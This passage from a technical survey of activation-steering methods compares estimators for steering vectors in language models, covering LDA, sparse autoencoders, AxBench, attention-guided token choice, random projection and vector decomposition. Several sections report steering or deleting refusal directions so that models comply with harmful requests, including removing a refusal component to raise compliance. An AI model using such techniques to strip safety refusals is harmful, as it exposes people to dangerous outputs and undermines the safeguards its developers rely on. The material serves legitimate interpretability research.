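In the favourable case, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) improves the direction as much as collecting five times as many pairs would. In the unfavourable case, it shrinks the concept along with the noise and returns a vector made almost entirely of small errors from the low-variance directions. This happens because LDA optimizes the direction for reading a concept rather than steering it.

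The developer also has to estimate S. At a width of 4,096, S has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but 256 activations in two classes can vary around their class averages along at most 254 directions. The measured variance in the other 3,842 directions is zero, so the estimate has no inverse. Regularisation, which adds a constant to every variance, makes it invertible. A very large constant gives the difference in means again, while a tiny one puts most of the weight on directions in which the sample happened not to vary.

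*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* compares the two estimators on refusal, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and a constant of 0.0001. The score is how many of 100 harmful requests the steered model complied with.

| Model and intervention | Difference in means | LDA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, adding the vector | 94 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, deleting the component along it | 72 | 6 |
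| Gemma 2 27B, adding the vector | 92 | 68 |
| Gemma 2 27B, deleting the component along it | 88 | 1 |

The paper attributes the weaker results to the large number of samples needed to estimate the covariance reliably. The small constant may have weakened the results further.

Other concepts could supply the missing data. A developer with 30 concepts and 40 pairs for each could subtract each concept's mean difference from its 40 differences, then pool all 1,200 results. These are too few to estimate the full matrix but may be enough to find the ten noisiest directions and delete them from v. In the example above, this would raise the cosine from 0.89 to 0.98 if the concept does not lie along one of the deleted directions.

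### Why perfect separation proves little

A linear classifier that separates all the positive activations from all the negative ones may seem to have found the concept. With 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, almost any labelling allows perfect separation, including one chosen by coin flips. Label each activation xᵢ with yᵢ = +1 or −1 and look for a vector w such that

xᵢ · w = yᵢ, for i = 1, …, 1,000

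These are 1,000 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. They have a solution whenever no activation is an exact weighted sum of the others, which holds for nearly any set of different texts. The solutions form a 3,096-dimensional space, so the data leave the direction largely undetermined. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, but a little variation along the rest is enough for an exact solution.

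The developer should therefore test the classifier on new texts. Retraining it on shuffled labels is a good control because its accuracy should stay at 100% on the training texts but drop to about 50% on new ones.

Im and Li show that the first training step of such a classifier, starting from weights near zero, points approximately along the difference in means. Later steps can move the weights away from that direction, particularly with few examples. Training to perfect accuracy can therefore make the vector worse for steering.

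### Selecting entries from a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders add information from outside the pairs, because they learn their dictionary of directions in advance from unlabelled text. Using one to clean a steering vector assumes that the model stores its features in superposition, that only a few features are active at once, and that the autoencoder has learned the right directions.

If the dictionary is right, selecting the relevant entries takes surprisingly few pairs. Suppose it has M entries, and the difference in an entry's strength has a standard deviation of σ across pairs. For an entry unrelated to the concept, the average over n pairs is typically off by σ/√n. The largest such error among all M entries is about σ√(2 ln M / n). An entry with a true average difference of δ therefore stands out when

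n > 2(σ/δ)² ln M

If σ is twice δ, this gives about 89 pairs for a dictionary of 65,536 entries and 139 pairs for one of 34 million. A dictionary 500 times as large needs only 56% more pairs. Selection then removes the noise in the discarded entries. If noise is spread evenly over 600 entries and the developer keeps 20, R falls by a factor of 30.

Real dictionaries often fall short of this ideal. Shi and colleagues describe cases where one feature is split across several entries, or where an entry does not activate on texts that contain its feature because a more specific entry activates instead. They also cite a test of a GPT-2 dictionary in which only 7 of 83 concept directions found by probes had an entry with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Public dictionaries exist for some popular models, but training a new one takes a lot of computation. Two published protocols for Gemma 2 2B use 500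 million tokens per dictionary.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, applied a softer form of selection to Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked 131,072 entries by the difference between the class averages divided by the sum of the class variances. They then multiplied the strengths of the top k entries by a factor m, left the rest unchanged and took the difference in means as usual. Because averaging is linear, the new vector is

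v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ Δⱼwⱼ

where the sum runs over the top k entries, Δⱼ is the average difference in the strength of entry j, and wⱼ is that entry's direction. The original noise is still there, but the selected entries now outweigh it.

The table gives the increase in outputs that showed the concept, in percentage points over the unsteered model.

| Concept | Difference in means | With denoising |
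|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 |
| Corrigibility | 28 | 30 |
| Short-term reward seeking | 12 | 18 |
| Amazon reviews | 38 | 44 |
| Political speech | 20 | 36 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 2 |

The average gain is about seven points, or three to four of the 50 test prompts per concept. Zhao and colleagues tried 35 combinations of k and m, and the best settings followed no simple pattern, so tuning may account for part of the gain. Some combinations were barely selective, amplifying 50,000 entries.

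### AxBench and the results that followed

Dictionary methods did worse in the largest comparison. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested 500 concepts at two layers in each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 72 positive and 72 negative examples per concept. For detection, they measured how often a text containing the concept scored above one without it (chance is 0.5). For steering, they used the 0-to-2 score described earlier, which combines grades for the concept, relevance and fluency.

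| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder entry, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder entry, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear classifier detected concepts as well as the difference in means but steered less than half as well. Choosing autoencoder entries by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but not steering. An entry that differs reliably between the classes therefore may not change the output.

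Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which adjusts a single vector by gradient descent until the model is more likely to write the positive examples, while also training the vector to detect the concept. With the same examples, its steering score was more than twice that of the difference in means, but it requires a training run for each concept.

A shortage of examples probably does not explain the low score for the difference in means. If R was between 9 and 13, as in the unmatched stories of Scherbakov and colleagues, 72 examples per side would give a cosine of 0.92 to 0.94. The data also contain two confounds. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive answers, while the model being steered wrote the negative ones. The positive instructions for each concept came from one genre (text, code or mathematics), while the negative ones came from all three. A difference in means picks up both confounds,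 so it might have done better with matched pairs.

Later work improved the results for autoencoders by choosing entries differently. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched entries to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and required at least 50 posts per tag. They discarded entries with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. On AxBench's scale, the selected entries came close to LoRA but scored below prompting. The whole procedure takes less than a day on one H100 machine for most of the forums they used. However, they kept the concepts with the best entries, while Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts in advance. A developer who wants to steer a specific concept may not find a good entry for it.

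Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, accounts for how adding one entry's direction changes the readings of entries that overlap with it. Morise estimates these changes from the autoencoder's weights, then chooses a combination of entries that brings the activation rates of all entries closer to those in the target texts. In tests of steering Llama 3.1 8B to ask seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives, the method beat that of Zhao and colleagues on six. However, it used 10,000 to 16,000 texts for each kind, so it does not solve the problem of having few examples.

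### Choosing the token and layer

Reading the activations at a different token can improve a vector without any new texts. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested this on 512 concepts in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. For each concept, they used 400 short statements and put an instruction before half of them, such as to play a person who is afraid of marriage. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which introduce the model's reply.

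At each layer, their method picks whichever of these tokens has the highest attention to the instruction. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much one token draws on others. The table gives the percentage of concepts that they steered successfully in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Concepts | Always the opening marker | Always the closing marker | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5 | 10.3 | 72.7 |
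| Love of a place | 76.7 | 20.0 | 77.9 |
| Personas | 46.4 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Experts | 36.3 | 54.7 | 78.6 |
| Moods | 72.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Average | 61.3 | 49.3 | 78.2 |

Nearly all fears seemed impossible to steer when the activations came from the closing marker, which earlier work had used. Taking the activations two tokens earlier in the same prompts made three quarters of the fears steerable. The model and its stored features were the same in both cases, so crowding cannot explain the failure. If little information about the instruction reaches a token, the gap D there is small and R is large. These steering vectors came from a supervised method, but Davarmanesh and colleagues found a similar pattern with the difference in means.

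They then replaced the yes-or-no labels with how much each prompt's token attended to the instruction, which raised the success rate above 90%. One can estimate how much this weighting helps from the additive model. Suppose the concept has a strength of 2 in half the pairs and is absent from the rest. Weighting each pair by its strength removes the pairs without the concept and gives the same precision as doubling the number of pairs. In general, weighting is equivalent to multiplying the number of pairs by the average squared strength divided by the square of the average strength.

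Attention also helped in choosing which layers to steer. In a test with 25 concepts, steering the layers with the most attention to the instruction worked much better than steering those with the least. For the 8B model, steering every layer worked best. For Llama 3.3 70B, steering about 70 of the 80 layers worked best, though steering half of them worked almost as well. The method adds little computation because the attention weights come from the same run as the activations. But it requires an instruction whose tokens can be tracked, and using a single fixed instruction per concept brings the wording problem described earlier.

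### Random projection into more dimensions

A concept may change how much a feature varies without changing its average. Suppose a feature's strength is +1 in half of the positive texts, −1 in the other half, and 0 in all the negative texts. The difference in means is zero no matter how many pairs the developer collects, but the average absolute strength is 1 in the positive texts and 0 in the negative ones.

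*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* introduces HiDRA, which transforms activations so that such differences show up in their mean. HiDRA multiplies each activation by a fixed random matrix with, for example, 8,192 rows, then applies LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values by a constant factor. This function is a weighted sum of its input and the input's absolute value. The developer calculates the difference in means in this larger space, adds it to the transformed activation, and reverses both steps to return to the original space.

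The paper motivates HiDRA with superposition, but the argument needs only a difference in variance between the classes. Perpendicular features could have that too.

HiDRA's gains are modest. With 128 examples per class, compliance with 100 harmful requests was one to six points higher with HiDRA than with an existing method based on means in all five models tested. In Gemma 2 9B, HiDRA lowered the average probability of six multiple-choice behaviours to 0.14, compared with 0.23 for contrastive activation addition. When the methods were used to strengthen the same behaviours, both averaged 0.62.

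At a width of 4,096, HiDRA's two projections also add about 67 million multiplications per token at each steered layer, roughly 30% of what a layer in an 8B model already does. HiDRA does not reduce sampling noise, so it is suited to cases when the difference in means misses the concept rather than when there are too few pairs.

### Splitting a vector into components

A stable vector may still combine several behaviours. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) separated these behaviours by training a small autoencoder on activation differences. The autoencoder has 16 entries, with four active on average, because they expected few concepts to vary within one dataset. They sampled 8,192 prompts with responses from each dataset and paired each positive activation with the most similar negative one, so they did not need texts matched in advance.

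Hiramatsu and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B at two layers, using one medical and one safety dataset. For each vector, a language model described the main change in each steered answer, and they measured how similar the descriptions were across 128 instructions. In seven of the eight settings, the components were more consistent on average (0.29 to 0.55) than the difference in means (0.14 to 0.24). In the eighth, the difference in means already concentrated on one topic, cyberattacks. They also used language models to discard redundant or irrelevant components, and a control showed that this filtering explains part of the improvement.

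The components helped explain why one vector had failed. This vector, the difference between unsafe and safe answers, should have made the models comply with harmful requests, but in three of the four settings it did not. The autoencoder revealed a refusal component inside it. Removing that component raised the compliance score (on a scale of 0 to 1) from 0.06 to 0.35 at Qwen's earlier layer and from 0.01 to 0.08 at Llama's. At the later layers, the score barely changed.

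*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) proves when this kind of splitting can recover the true directions from pairs that differ in several unknown concepts. The concepts must be linear, and each must stay fixed in some of the pairs in which the others change. The model can use superposition to store far more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as the number that vary within the pairs does not exceed the number of dimensions.

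The recovery score is the correlation between the learned components and the true labels. On a Gemma 2 2B dataset with two correlated concepts, the method scored 0.90, against 0.58 for a public autoencoder and 0.77 for a classifier trained on the labels. On the sycophancy and refusal datasets, it scored 0.71 and 0.62, while the classifier scored 1.00 and 0.90, so reliable labels are worth using when a developer already has them.

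### Matching the remedy to the symptom

Trying other tokens and layers first makes sense because it needs no new texts or training. Any new vector should be compared with the plain difference in means, with the steering strength tuned separately for each.

| Symptom | Remedy to try |
|---|---|
| Vectors from two halves of the pairs disagree | Another token or layer, closer matching, or deleting noisy directions found with other concepts |
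| A few extreme pairs change the vector | Median of the pair differences |
| The concept is strong in some pairs and weak in others | Weighting pairs by the concept's strength |
| The halves agree, but the vector follows topic, length or wording | Rebalancing the pairs |
| The vector combines several behaviours, and thousands of examples are available | A small autoencoder trained on the differences |
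| A good dictionary exists for the model | Selecting a few entries and testing each by steering |
| The means barely differ, but a nonlinear classifier works on new texts | Random projection |
| The direction is stable, but steering is weak | Another layer, a vector trained on the outputs such as ReFT-r1, or a prompt |
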